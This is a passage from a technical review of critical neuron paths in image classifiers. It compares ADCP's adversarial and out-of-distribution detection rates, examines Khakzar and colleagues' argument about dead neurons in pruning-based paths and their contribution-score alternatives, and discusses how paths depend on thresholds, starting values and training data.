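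Other researchers doubt that this improves testing. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the layer is the smallest meaningful unit, because the neurons in a layer depend on each other, and that Neuron Path Coverage misses these correlations. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that choosing test images by coverage criteria, including Neuron Path Coverage, is neither effective nor efficient. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Software testers still use critical paths, for example in *DeepCNP*, which generates test images by aligning critical neuron paths.

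### ADCP against the other paths

Neither relevance paths nor effective paths are chains, so for the comparison Zhao and colleagues merged each method's paths by class, drew 21 random chains from each class path and scored them with SVDD. For effective paths, they also ran the original similarity measure. The table shows detection rates in per cent, with 5% false alarms. The column for ADCP with only FGSM comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

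| Network, dataset and attack | Chains from relevance paths | Effective paths, similarity | Chains from effective paths | ADCP, search sees FGSM only | ADCP, search sees all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, C&W | 34.54 | 38.59 | 33.24 | 30.86 | 85.04 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, FGSM | 55.26 | 44.82 | 59.00 | 100.0 | 99.65 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, JSMA | 95.92 | 93.47 | 95.66 | 92.44 | 97.46 |
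| LeNet, MNIST, FGSM | 97.13 | 64.14 | 95.10 | 99.96 | 93.99 |
| ResNet, SVHN, C&W | 16.86 | 52.03 | 17.33 | 17.62 | 59.63 |
| Mean of the 20 cases without FGSM | 64.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 86.1 |

When the search uses all five attacks, ADCP has the highest detection rate in nearly every case. Its lead is largest for C&W and DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where it detects about 85% of the images and the other paths detect 33% to 41%. The AUROC gap for C&W is smaller, with 0.976 for ADCP and 0.856 to 0.867 for the others. ADCP's lead is small on some attacks, such as JSMA on VGG-16, and for FGSM on LeNet it is behind the chains from both other methods.

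The comparison favors ADCP, however, because each of its chains went through 5,000 rounds of selection on the attacks used in the test, while the other methods' chains are drawn at random. When ADCP selects chains using only FGSM, its average detection rate over the 20 cases with other attacks is 65.9%, within two points of the three alternatives. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet with C&W, it does worse than all three.

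A likely reason is that FGSM images are too easy to detect on that network. Random chains from relevance paths already detect 99.91% of them, so a search that uses only FGSM images has almost nothing to improve and barely changes the chains. The search needs anomalies that are hard to detect, and it learns mainly to detect those.

When the chains are selected on FGSM alone, the detection rates for C&W and DeepFool are between 17% and 31% on both ResNets. Zhao and colleagues say that these chains generalise well, but those rates are too low to support the claim for these two attacks on the ResNets. The chains do beat Local Intrinsic Dimensionality, a detector that also learns from FGSM alone. Zhao and colleagues point out that in practice one rarely knows what kind of attack to expect, so the FGSM-only version is closer to how a detector would be used.

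Compared with established detectors that don't use paths, the full version of ADCP had the best detection rate in 11 of 25 cases and the second best in 8. But on the SVHN ResNet, ADCP detected 59.63% of C&W images, while Feature Squeezing, which simplifies an image and checks whether the prediction changes, detected 96.63%.

ADCP may not take less computing time, either, although it avoids extracting a path for every training image. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, relevance paths take 9.43 seconds per image, or 471,500 seconds for the 50,000 training images. Effective paths take 5.72 seconds per image, or 286,000 seconds in total (the paper prints 28,600, apparently missing a digit). The 5,000 mutations take 9,681 seconds, but a complete detector needs 21 chains for each of ten classes. If the measured time is for one class, the total is about 2 million seconds, over four times as long as relevance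 paths take. If it covers all ten classes, the total is about 203,000 seconds, less than either alternative. Zhao and colleagues don't say which, but they acknowledge that the search may take too much computation for large networks with many classes.

### Unfamiliar images and noise

ADCP's results on out-of-distribution images are better and more consistent. Across 18 combinations of network and out-of-distribution dataset, it detects 98.5% of the images on average and at least 90.69% in every case. Random chains from either of the other methods average about 92%, and the original similarity measure for effective paths averages only 61%. Both CIFAR-10 networks do worst on SVHN, the dataset least like the TinyImageNet photographs used in the search. For the ResNet on SVHN, the gap between ADCP and chains from relevance paths is only two points.

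*A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by three of the same researchers, applies SVDD to the outputs of whole layers instead of chains. It averages 94.0% on the same 18 combinations, about 4.5 points below the selected chains. Zhao and colleagues name this detector as a baseline for adversarial images but give no results for it. *Cluster Paths* (2025) also detects out-of-distribution images by their rare or unique paths, but leaves out the early convolutional layers because they mainly extract simple features.

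For Gaussian and uniform noise on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, the best random starting chain did about as well as the best chain selected by the search. The whole-layer detector caught at least 99.66% of this noise on every network. Noise apparently disturbs so many activations that it hardly matters which ones the detector uses.

Fooling images are meaningless pictures that an algorithm has evolved until the network assigns them a class with high confidence. Similarity between effective paths detects between 0.04% and 8.47% of them, depending on the network. Zhao and colleagues explain that an image the network classifies confidently gets nearly the same path as a normal image. But random chains from the same effective paths detect 100% of them when SVDD compares activations. The paths apparently include the neurons needed to detect fooling images, but the information is in how strongly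 those neurons respond, which a list of synapses doesn't record.

Chains that Zhao and colleagues selected on adversarial images detect out-of-distribution images and noise about as well as chains selected for that purpose. But chains selected on out-of-distribution images are slightly worse at detecting most adversarial attacks and much worse at detecting a few.

### Normal images from the test set

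The normal images used to guide the search and the images used to set the final thresholds both come from the test set. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and Zhao and colleagues chose the number of adversarial images to roughly match. They don't mention holding back any normal test images for the final measurement, or say whether it reuses the adversarial images from the search.

This probably inflates the results somewhat. A detection rate of 85% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and choosing the best of thousands of chains favours those that scored well on these images by chance. This could add a few points, enough to explain the lead on JSMA with VGG-16 but not the 50-point lead on C&W. Using a separate set of normal images for the search would remove the problem, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so it would be easy to set some aside before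 training the network.

### Does a detection path explain the decision?

The search never measures whether a chain's neurons influence the prediction. In the toy network from the first section, the neuron d is ReLU(a1 − 2·a2). Suppose a1 is less than twice a2 for every normal image of a class. Then d is 0 for all of them, so neither an effective path nor a relevance path would contain it. But an anomaly with a1 = 5 and a2 = 1 gives d = 3, so a chain through d would detect it, although the chain would not explain why the network assigns normal images to the class.

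The method also ignores the connections between the chain's neurons. SVDD receives a list of activations, and the search doesn't look at weights, so the weight between two neighbouring neurons in a chain may be near zero. Zhao and colleagues criticise detectors that treat layers independently. SVDD improves on these because it can detect an unusual combination of activations even if each one is normal, but it could do this for any group of neurons. Running the same search on equally large groups of neurons from anywhere in the network could test whether the one-per-layer rule helps.

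The head-to-head test also suggests that detecting anomalies and supporting a decision are different properties. Xie and colleagues showed that relevance paths matter greatly to predictions, yet chains drawn at random from those paths detected far fewer C&W images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet than chains selected using anomalies. Zhao and colleagues sensibly call their own chains "critical detection paths" and earlier ones "critical decision paths". They also hope that a better selection method will make the detection results more interpretable. To support that, they would need to show that ablating the neurons on a class's 21 chains changes its predictions more often than ablating 21 random chains.

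## Selected paths that contain neurons the image never activated

Some of Zhao and colleagues' chains may run through neurons that are dead for every normal image of a class. This does no harm when the chains are used for detection, but it would if they were used to explain predictions. Khakzar and colleagues found dead neurons in paths that are supposed to explain predictions. They object that a subnetwork can reproduce a network's output without being the path through which the network computed that output from the image.

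### The other pair in the toy network

In the toy network from the first section, the image gives a1 = 3, a2 = 2, d = 0 and e = 3, and the output is 3. Keeping only {a2, e} preserves the output, and so does keeping only {a1, d}, because removing a2 removes the negative input to d, which then becomes ReLU(3) = 3.

The two pairs have the same size and the same output, so the pruning objective scores them equally. But only {a2, e} contributed to the output when the network processed the image, because d was at zero and a1's only synapse leads to d.

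Pruning a neuron with negative weights raises the sums it fed, which may activate some neurons that were inactive for the image. Control gates can have the same effect without removing anything. For example, a gate of 1.4 on a1 raises it to 4.2, and d becomes ReLU(4.2 − 4) = 0.2.

Khakzar and colleagues call a sparse path undesirable if it contains neurons that were inactive in the full network and became active because other neurons were removed. If d detects wheels and the image shows a cat, an explanation based on the path {a1, d} would attribute the prediction to a wheel that the full network never detected.

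### A greedy algorithm that keeps dead neurons

To show that the pruning objective allows such paths, Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for them on purpose. It starts with all neurons and gives each one a score:

s = |a · ∂y/∂a|

Here a is the neuron's activation and ∂y/∂a is the gradient, which measures how fast the output y changes when a changes slightly. Like Liu and colleagues' contributions for feature maps, the score estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The algorithm removes the neurons with the lowest scores, recomputes the scores and repeats until the path is small enough. It differs from an ordinary greedy algorithm only in that it never removes neurons whose score is exactly zero, which the ordinary algorithm would remove first.

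In the toy network, d scores zero because its activation is zero. The neuron a1 also scores zero, because its only synapse leads to a dead neuron and its gradient is zero. Both are exempt. The other two neurons, a2 and e, each score 3. If the algorithm removes a2, d becomes active and the output stays at 3. If it removes e, the output falls to 0. The scores don't reflect this difference because the gradient only describes small changes, under which d stays dead.

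Removing a2 reduces e to zero, so e also becomes exempt. The algorithm would then keep e even though it no longer has any effect.

An ordinary greedy algorithm would have removed a1 and d first and ended with {a2, e}. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) used the same score this way in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. They ranked the neurons once, set the lowest to zero, and found that they could remove about half of the neurons without changing the output. Neurons that have been removed can't become active later. The greedy algorithm of 2021 is therefore evidence about what the pruning objective permits, not that sensible pruning methods choose such paths.

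It is also unclear how well the greedy paths satisfy the objective. The algorithm doesn't check the output as it removes neurons, and Khakzar and colleagues don't report how much the output has changed once 90% of them are gone.

### Why dead neurons get no credit

Khakzar and colleagues support their objection with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. To find a neuron's Shapley value, one removes some of the other neurons in its layer, measures how much the output changes when the neuron is added to those that remain, and averages over all possible groups. With N neurons in the layer and v(C) as the output when only the group C is present, neuron j gets

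φⱼ = Σ [|C|! · (N − |C| − 1)! / N!] · (v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C))

where the sum runs over all groups C that don't contain j. The weights make this the average over all the orders in which the neurons could be added.

They prove in a lemma that a dead neuron always has a Shapley value of zero. Removing a neuron means setting it to zero, and a dead neuron is already zero, so every difference in the sum is zero.

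In the toy network's second layer, the Shapley value is accordingly 0 for d and 3 for e. In the first layer, the output is 0 with neither neuron and 3 with a1 alone, a2 alone or both, so each neuron gets 1.5. Neuron a1 gets as much credit as a2, although nothing from a1 reached the output, because the average includes the case in which a2 is missing and d becomes active. So the Shapley value excludes dead neurons, but its average relies on the same kind of artificial situation that Khakzar and colleagues object to in pruning.

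The lemma also depends on Khakzar and colleagues' reading of a zero as an absent feature. One could instead compare a neuron with its usual value. Suppose d is 1 for a typical image. The output would then be 4, so d's value of 0 on this image lowers the output by 1, and its contribution is −1. A person might well give this kind of reason for a decision, for example that an animal can't be a zebra because it has no stripes. Khakzar's dissertation, *Rethinking Feature Attribution* (2023), includes the choice of what to put in place of a removed feature among its open problems, although its examples are about pixels.

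### How many dead neurons the methods select

Khakzar and colleagues extracted paths from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, each with 10% of the neurons, and counted how many of the selected neurons had been dead in the full network. About 69% of the neurons selected by the greedy algorithm were dead, compared with about 8% for Distillation Guided Routing when the gates started at 1, as Wang and colleagues do. Gates started at random values between 0 and 1 drifted further from the active neurons. The paths that Khakzar and colleagues propose contain no dead neurons, by construction. For paths with 20% and 1% of the neurons, every pruning method again selected some dead neurons.

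According to Khakzar's dissertation, an image activates roughly 60% of the neurons in a VGG network, so about 40% of a randomly selected tenth would be dead. The greedy algorithm's 69% is well above that, as expected from a rule that protects dead neurons. At 8%, the gates select dead neurons only about a fifth as often as random selection would. But a tenth of VGG-16 is about 1.35 million neurons, so 8% is still more than 100,000 dead neurons per image.

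The greedy result also implies that many dead neurons became active during pruning. If 40% of the network starts out dead, and originally dead neurons in the final path make up 7% of the network, the algorithm must have removed originally dead neurons amounting to a third of the network. If it followed its rule, they must have become active before it removed them.

Of the other methods described so far, effective paths and relevance paths can't select dead neurons, but channel methods are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues put one gate on each channel, while the version that Khakzar and colleagues describe has one gate for each neuron, so the 8% applies to a close variant of the published method. A channel path includes every position of its channels, so counting its originally dead neurons would give a high figure even if none had become active. It would be better to count the positions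 that are zero in the full network and positive in the gated one, but Khakzar and colleagues don't report this.

### What starting at 1 protects

Wang and colleagues could reply that their procedure starts from the full network and stays close to it. The toy network shows why this helps. With all gates at 1, d is dead, so the gates of a1 and d don't affect the output. Only the penalty acts on them, and they fall. The gates of a2 and e do affect the output, which keeps them from falling to zero. As a1 shrinks relative to a2, the sum that feeds d becomes more negative, so d stays dead and the descent ends at {a2, e}.

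Random starting gates remove this protection. If the gates of a1 and a2 start at random values between 0 and 1, d starts out active whenever a1's gate is more than 4/3 of a2's, which happens with probability 3/8. Gradient descent may then strengthen d instead of switching it off.

Khakzar and colleagues accept much of this. They found that gates started at 1 select paths fairly similar to their own, and they think this explains why Wang and colleagues saw meaningful paths. But the starting point and the small number of steps provide the protection against selecting inactive neurons. The loss function has no term that penalises activating a neuron the image left inactive, so {a1, d} and {a2, e} would satisfy it equally well. A more thorough optimiser might reach a lower loss but produce a worse explanation.

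A simple repair is to fix the gate of every originally dead neuron at zero. In the toy network, this leaves {a2, e} as the only pair that works. Khakzar describes a related restriction in *Rethinking Feature Attribution*. Another group searched for the smallest part of an image that preserves a prediction, but such searches often end in trivial solutions that only exploit quirks of the network. The group blocked the gradient at all neurons that the original image hadn't activated, and this alone avoided most of those solutions.

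### When a woken neuron matters

Whether a path can include a neuron that became active only after other neurons were removed depends on what the path is for. The path {a1, d} can serve as a smaller network that gives the same answer, since it returns 3, but it can't show how the original network arrived at that answer, because d was inactive at the time.

Even when a path serves as an explanation, the number of woken neurons may matter less than how much they contribute to the class score. Khakzar and colleagues report only the count, so the 8% could supply half of that score or almost none of it. One could find out by setting the woken neurons in the finished path back to zero and checking whether the prediction stays the same. In the toy network, this would reduce the output of {a1, d} from 3 to 0, so that path depends entirely on its woken neuron. If the gated VGG-16's predictions mostly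 stayed the same, the 8% would be a minor flaw and the paths would still be usable.

The pair {a1, d} also shows that the network has a second way of reaching 3, which a2 normally suppresses. This would matter if, say, an attacker silenced a2. But it describes how the network would behave under other conditions, so it would be wrong to present it as the reason for this prediction.

Waking also complicates ablation experiments. In the toy network, the whole of the original output came through a2, yet ablating a2 leaves the output at 3, which makes a2 look unimportant. In a large network, waking can also make the ablated neurons look more important than they were. When Xie and colleagues ablated the relevance path in VGG-16, the prediction changed for every CIFAR-10 image. Some of that effect may have come from dead neurons outside the path that woke up and supported another class. Ablating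 the path and all the dead neurons together would separate the loss of the original evidence from the effect of waking.

### Ranking neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues score each neuron's contribution to the original output in two ways and keep the highest-scoring neurons, instead of searching for a subnetwork with the same output.

NeuronMCT (for Marginal Contribution Taylor) estimates how much the output would change if one neuron were set to zero. Measuring this exactly takes one run of the network per neuron, or about 13.5 million runs for a single image in VGG-16. NeuronMCT instead uses the score c = |a · ∂y/∂a|, which takes one forward and one backward pass for all neurons together. The greedy algorithm uses the same score, but NeuronMCT ranks the neurons only once, in the intact network, and does not exempt dead neurons, so they come last.

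NeuronIntGrad uses integrated gradients, a method that others had developed for scoring input pixels. It scales the activations of a whole layer up from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. With a as the list of the layer's activations, neuron j gets

cⱼ = aⱼ · ∫ ∂y(α·a)/∂aⱼ dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps. They chose this score because it is a version of the Shapley value for quantities that vary continuously. Computing the exact Shapley value is infeasible, since in a layer of only 100 neurons each neuron can join 2⁹⁹ groups. Their printed formula scales only the activation of neuron j. But they rely on the contributions in a layer adding up to the output minus the output with that layer set to zero, which holds only if all activations in the layer are scaled together.

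Both scores identify the image's route through the toy network. For NeuronMCT, a2 gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and e gets 3 × 1 = 3, while a1 and d get 0. For NeuronIntGrad, scaling the first layer by α gives d = ReLU(3α − 4α), which is zero for every α. The gradient is therefore always 1.5 for a2 and 0 for a1, and the scores match NeuronMCT's. Keeping the top two neurons gives {a2, e}. Here the approximations describe the image's route better than the exact Shapley value, which splits the credit between a1 and a2.

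The two scores differ if we add a constant of 0.5 to d's sum, so that d = ReLU(a1 − 2·a2 + 0.5). For the image, d is still dead because the sum is −0.5, and NeuronMCT gives the same scores as before. But when the first layer is scaled by α, the sum is 0.5 − α, so d is active while α is below 0.5. NeuronIntGrad then gives 1.5 to a1, 1.0 to a2 and 3 to e. The top two are now a1 and e, which no synapse connects. A selection without dead neurons can still include active neurons that feed only dead ones, and ranking neurons one by one doesn't guarantee a connected path.

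Khakzar and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers together and keep those above a threshold. They justify this by pointing out that the contributions in each layer add up to a comparable total, the change in output when the layer is zeroed. But VGG-16's first layer has 3.2 million neurons and its first fully connected layer has 4,096, so if the totals were equal, the average contribution in the first layer would be 784 times smaller. A shared threshold will therefore tend to keep a larger share of the neurons in late layers than in early ones. NeuronMCT also ignores signs when ranking, so a neuron that lowers the score counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

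### Can the selected neurons make the prediction?

Neither score measures whether the path alone gives the same prediction. The 2019 paper provides some evidence, because it sets the neurons outside the path to zero. In ResNet-50, removing 70% of the neurons changed the output by 15% on average, and removing more than 80% changed it considerably. Paths with 10% of the neurons are therefore probably too small to give the same prediction alone.

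Pruning finds paths that reproduce the output but may contain neurons that the image never activated, while contribution scores find paths of active neurons that may not reproduce the output. A path can contain only active neurons and still reproduce the output. Xie and colleagues' relevance paths contain only active neurons, and ablating everything else hardly changed VGG-16's predictions on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, those paths were more than twice as large and still preserved fewer of the predictions, so a path of active neurons may have to be much larger there than Wang and colleagues' channel paths suggest.

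To visualise what the different paths encode, Khakzar and colleagues restricted VGG-16 to an image's path and generated a new image that maximised the restricted network's response. They did this for a photograph of figs, with paths of only 2% of the neurons. The NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad paths produced figs, while the paths from pruning produced something like noise, except when the gates started at 1. For a photograph of a bird, they also visualised each path's most important neuron in the last convolutional layer. The neuron found with the contribution scores responds to the bird's eye, and the one found with gates started at 1 responds to feathers. The neurons found with the other methods had no visible relation to the bird.

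These examples fit the counts, but there are few of them. When Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to all neurons that were active for the image, the generated picture resembled the original photograph. Any group of neurons that the figs activated might therefore produce something like figs. A random 2% of the active neurons would have been a useful control, to show how much the ranking adds beyond excluding the dead neurons.

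### Freezing everything outside the path

To use a path of contributing neurons for explanation, Khakzar and colleagues replace each neuron outside the path with a constant, its activation on the image, instead of setting it to zero. The network's output for this image therefore stays the same, and no inactive neuron becomes active. When the pixels change, only neurons on the path can respond.

With this setup they prove that the paths are locally linear. Since a ReLU network is linear while its activation pattern stays fixed, the question is how far the image can change before a neuron switches between dead and active. The distance from the image to the point at which a given neuron switches is

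|z| / ‖∇z‖

where z is the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU and ‖∇z‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the input. The smallest such distance over all neurons is the radius of a ball around the image in which the network is linear.

Their Proposition 4 states that if every neuron on the path is active, the network with everything else frozen is linear in a ball of positive radius. Proposition 5 states that paths from NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad contain only active neurons whenever the threshold is above zero, because an inactive neuron contributes zero.

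If we treat a1 and a2 as the inputs of the toy network, only the neurons d and e can switch on or off. The sum for d is −1 and its gradient is (1, −2), with length 2.24, so the nearest input that activates d is 0.45 away. The sum for e is 3 and its gradient has length 1.5, so the nearest input at which e becomes inactive is 2 away. The full toy network is therefore linear within a radius of 0.45. If the path contains only e and d is frozen at zero, the radius grows to 2.

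The example also shows that the propositions establish little. The full network is also linear in a ball, though a smaller one. Its radius would be zero only if some neuron's sum were exactly zero, which should almost never happen. On the poster for their paper, Khakzar and colleagues nevertheless contrast their paths with the original network, which they describe as not locally linear. The useful difference would be the size of the ball, because a network with millions of neurons is likely to have some that are extremely close to switching. The propositions give no lower bound for the radius of the frozen network's ball, and the paper reports no measured radii.

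Linearity doesn't separate good paths from bad ones either. For the path {a1, d}, a2 is frozen at 2 and e at 3. Then d = ReLU(a1 − 4), which is zero for every a1 below 4, so this network is also linear near the image, with a gradient of zero. The frozen network can't use the second route because freezing a2 keeps d at zero.

### Turning a path into an attribution map

Khakzar and colleagues use the path to make a saliency map, which they call an attribution map. They take the gradient of the frozen network's output with respect to the pixels and call it the pathway gradient. A pixel can have a nonzero value only if at least one chain of selected neurons connects it to the output. If the path contained all active neurons, the result would be the network's plain gradient, because dead neurons pass on no gradient. The map differs from the plain gradient because the path leaves out active neurons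 with small contributions.

They expect this to work better than scoring pixels directly because a single pixel rarely matters. Removing any one pixel from a photograph of a dog changes almost nothing, so all of the dog's pixels would get low scores. A neuron responds to a group of pixels that tend to occur together, such as an ear, and its contribution is that of the whole group.

They ran three tests on the maps, using paths with 30% of the neurons for ResNet-50 unless they specified otherwise:

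- Parameter randomization. They replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the maps before and after on 1,000 ImageNet images. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network has learned. The pathway gradient changed as it should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method with crisp images, is known to fail this test because it mainly reconstructs the photograph.
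- Input degradation. They removed the pixels with the lowest values first and measured how much the output of the original network changed. A good map ranks unimportant pixels low, so the change should be small.
- Remove-and-retrain. They removed the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the highest values from the images, trained a new network on what was left and measured its accuracy. If the map had found the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. Retraining rules out the possibility that a network fails only because it has never seen images with holes in them. The cost limited this test to CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species.

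The table gives the area under the curve for the second and third tests. Lower is better for both. "On pixels" means the same score was applied to the input instead of the neurons.

| Method | Degradation, ImageNet | Remove-and-retrain, CIFAR-10 | Remove-and-retrain, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| MCT on pixels | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
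| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway gradient is far better than the same scores on pixels. It is also far better than the plain gradient, and this comparison is more informative because a path of all active neurons gives the plain gradient. Selecting among the active neurons therefore improves the maps.

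### What a good map says about its path

Khakzar and colleagues conclude from these tests that the selected paths correspond to critical features of the input. The results for Grad-CAM weaken that inference. Grad-CAM adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, without selecting a path, and it does about as well as the unsmoothed pathway gradient in all three columns. A method can therefore find the important pixels without identifying any neurons in the other layers.

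Smoothing the map after it is computed also lowers the CIFAR-10 figure from 0.574 to 0.524, a larger change than switching from NeuronMCT to NeuronIntGrad produces. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that smooth maps have an advantage in remove-and-retrain. Since smoothing doesn't change the path, the score depends partly on something other than which neurons are on it.

The maps from the 2019 paper, which the group calls PruneGrad, support the same conclusion. That method sets the unselected neurons to zero instead of freezing them, so its network gives a somewhat different output for the image. Khakzar and colleagues reported that it beat the other methods on the same kinds of test. The two procedures treat neurons outside the path differently but both give good maps, so a good map is little evidence for either account of how the network makes its prediction. In the 2019 tests, however, removing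 95% of the neurons made the maps worse on remove-and-retrain, apparently because the path had lost important neurons.

The experiment also includes no results for the pruning paths it is meant to discredit. Khakzar and colleagues consider it senseless to compute maps from these paths, because they don't contain the critical information. This is reasonable for the greedy algorithm, since most of the neurons it selects are dead and pass on no gradient. But about 92% of the neurons selected by gates started at 1 were active, so a pathway gradient is easy to compute for them. If the resulting maps did as well as the ones from NeuronIntGrad, the tests couldn't distinguish a path with 8% dead neurons from one with none.

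## How much paths change with settings, method and training

Khakzar and colleagues ran all their extraction methods on the same VGG-16 and the same 1,000 images, so any difference between the resulting paths comes from the method. Among the pruning methods, only Distillation Guided Routing with gates initialized to 1 gave paths that overlapped well, by Jaccard similarity, with those from the two contribution scores, NeuronIntGrad and NeuronMCT. Distillation Guided Routing with randomly initialized gates and the greedy algorithm both selected largely different neurons. This held for paths with 20%, 10% and 1% of the neurons.

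The dead neurons in the pruning paths limit how high these similarities can be, because the contribution scores never select dead neurons. If two paths of equal size share a fraction x of their neurons, their Jaccard similarity is x / (2 − x). About 8% of the neurons on the paths from gates started at 1 had been dead, so x is at most 0.92 and the similarity at most 0.85. For the greedy algorithm, with 69% dead neurons, the limit is 0.18. Two random tenths of the network have a similarity of about 0.05. This rises to about 0.09 for two methods that agree only on avoiding dead neurons, since both then choose from the roughly 60% of neurons that an image activates.

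The paths selected by the two contribution scores, NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad, overlap more towards the final layers, and Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the overall difference comes from the earlier ones. Some of the late agreement follows from how the scores are computed. A class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so for that layer both methods compute activation times weight, except that NeuronMCT ignores the sign. In earlier layers, more ReLUs lie between a neuron and the output, and the gradient can change as NeuronIntGrad scales the activations up from zero, so the two scores can differ more. The first two blocks of VGG-16 contain 71% of its neurons, so the similarity over the whole network can be low even if the methods agree on the late layers, where one would expect class-specific features.

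### Starting values and the order of removal

Wang and colleagues started all gates at 1 without discussing the choice. In the toy network, the starting values can determine whether a neuron is active. If the gates start at 0.9 for a1, 0.3 for a2, and 1 for d and e, the activations of a1 and a2 become 2.7 and 0.6. Then d = 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5, so d is active before the first gradient step, while e falls to 0.9 and the output to 2.4.

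Near this starting point, the output equals 3·g1 − g2, where g1 and g2 are the gates of a1 and a2. Gradient descent raises g1 and lowers g2 to bring the output back up to 3. The penalty also pushes g2 down, and the descent moves toward {a1, d}. In the original network a2 supplied the whole output, but near this starting point it reduces the output.

The gates' starting values also matter when two channels do the same job. Suppose two identical channels each add 1.5 to an output of 3. Gates of 1 and 1 preserve the output, and so do gates of 2 and 0. Both pairs add up to 2, so they have the same penalty and the same loss. The two gates always receive the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes. Gates started at 1 stay equal, while gates started at 0.9 and 0.3 end at about 1.3 and 0.7. Both channels stay on the path, but the input to Wang and colleagues' detector changes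 because it consists of the gate values.

Methods without random starting values can still depend on the order in which they test the units. In the toy network, suppose we test the neurons one by one and remove each if the output stays at 3. If we begin with a1, we can remove it but must then keep a2, and we end with {a2, e}. If we begin with a2, removing it activates d and the output stays at 3, so we end with {a1, d}. Starting with the second layer avoids the problem here because we remove d while it is still inactive, and the result is {a2, e} whatever order we follow within each layer.

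In larger networks, the subnetwork found depends on the search order even when the search runs backwards. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tests this in language models, where researchers call a subnetwork responsible for a behaviour a circuit. It uses ACDC, a widely used method that works back from the output and removes the connections that matter least. Changing the order of the attention heads within each layer, while keeping ACDC's threshold and the order of the layers fixed, produced substantially different circuits. Researchers usually regard ACDC as largely deterministic.

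### The threshold

Effective paths have no starting values, but they depend on a threshold θ. Qiu and colleagues varied θ from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested detection on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Detection hardly changed between 0.5 and 1.0 and was slightly worse at 0.3. Gan and colleagues found a larger effect for their own detector. The path at θ = 0.3 was about a tenth the size of the path at θ = 1.0.

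The smaller path lies entirely inside the larger one because, for each neuron, the rule follows the same ranked list of products and continues further down it when θ is higher. With products of 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, it keeps the largest one at θ = 0.3 and the largest three at θ = 1.0. When one set contains the other, their Jaccard similarity is the ratio of their sizes, so the two paths of the same image have a similarity of about 0.1. The class paths of two different digits in LeNet-5 have an average similarity of around 0.5. By this measure, changing θ can alter a path more than changing the class does, although θ doesn't affect how each neuron's synapses are ranked.

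Detection works about as well with a large path as with one several times smaller, so detection accuracy can't determine which size is right. It doesn't determine the right unit either, since on AlexNet Qiu and colleagues detected adversarial images equally well when they compared paths by weights instead of synapses. They chose θ = 0.5 to save storage and computing time, which is a sensible reason for a detector. But a claim such as "a fifth of the synapses carries the prediction" depends on the threshold, so papers that make such claims should report the share at several values of θ.

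### Which images go into a class path

A class path also depends on the images used to extract it. Żukowska and colleagues tested this on circuits in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they extracted 20 circuits from 8 images each, 20 from 16 images each, and so on up to 128. The mean Jaccard similarity between circuits of the same class rose with the number of images. They attribute the rise to larger samples capturing more of the variety within a class. Larger samples from one pool also share more images, which may explain part of it.

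*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits in language models also changed when the data was resampled. It used EAP-IG, which scores connections with integrated gradients, the technique behind NeuronIntGrad, and found larger models less stable. It names two possible causes. Several different circuits may satisfy the selection criteria, or a few connections close to the threshold may be moving in and out of the circuit. The second would be much less worrying, because the core of the circuit would stay the same.

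Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a remedy that works with any extraction method, and test it on ResNets among other networks. They delete each image from the class's set with some probability p, extract a path from the images that remain, and repeat this many times. If a unit is on more than a share τ of these paths, they keep it. If it is missing from more than a share τ, they leave it out. For the units in between, the method makes no decision, and these don't enter the final path either. They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions stay the same if someone adds, deletes or replaces up to r images, where

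r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, ln 0.55 / ln 0.9 is 5.67, so r is 5.

This procedure could also filter the unions of image paths that Qiu and colleagues use as class paths. If a synapse is on the paths of k images, a random subset contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which exceeds 0.95 once k reaches 29. For a class of 1,000 tabby cat images, the procedure would keep synapses on the paths of at least 29 images and drop those on the paths of only one or two.

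Anani and colleagues report that their paths are smaller and more accurate, with up to 56% higher accuracy on images that differ from those used to find the path. Their path for "African crocodile" keeps neurons for teeth and drops neurons for birds, which had presumably entered because some of the photographs contained birds. However, the guarantee covers only five replaced photographs, while two separate batches of 100 crocodile photographs differ by 100 replacements. It also does not cover a change of extraction method or threshold.

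### Paths during training

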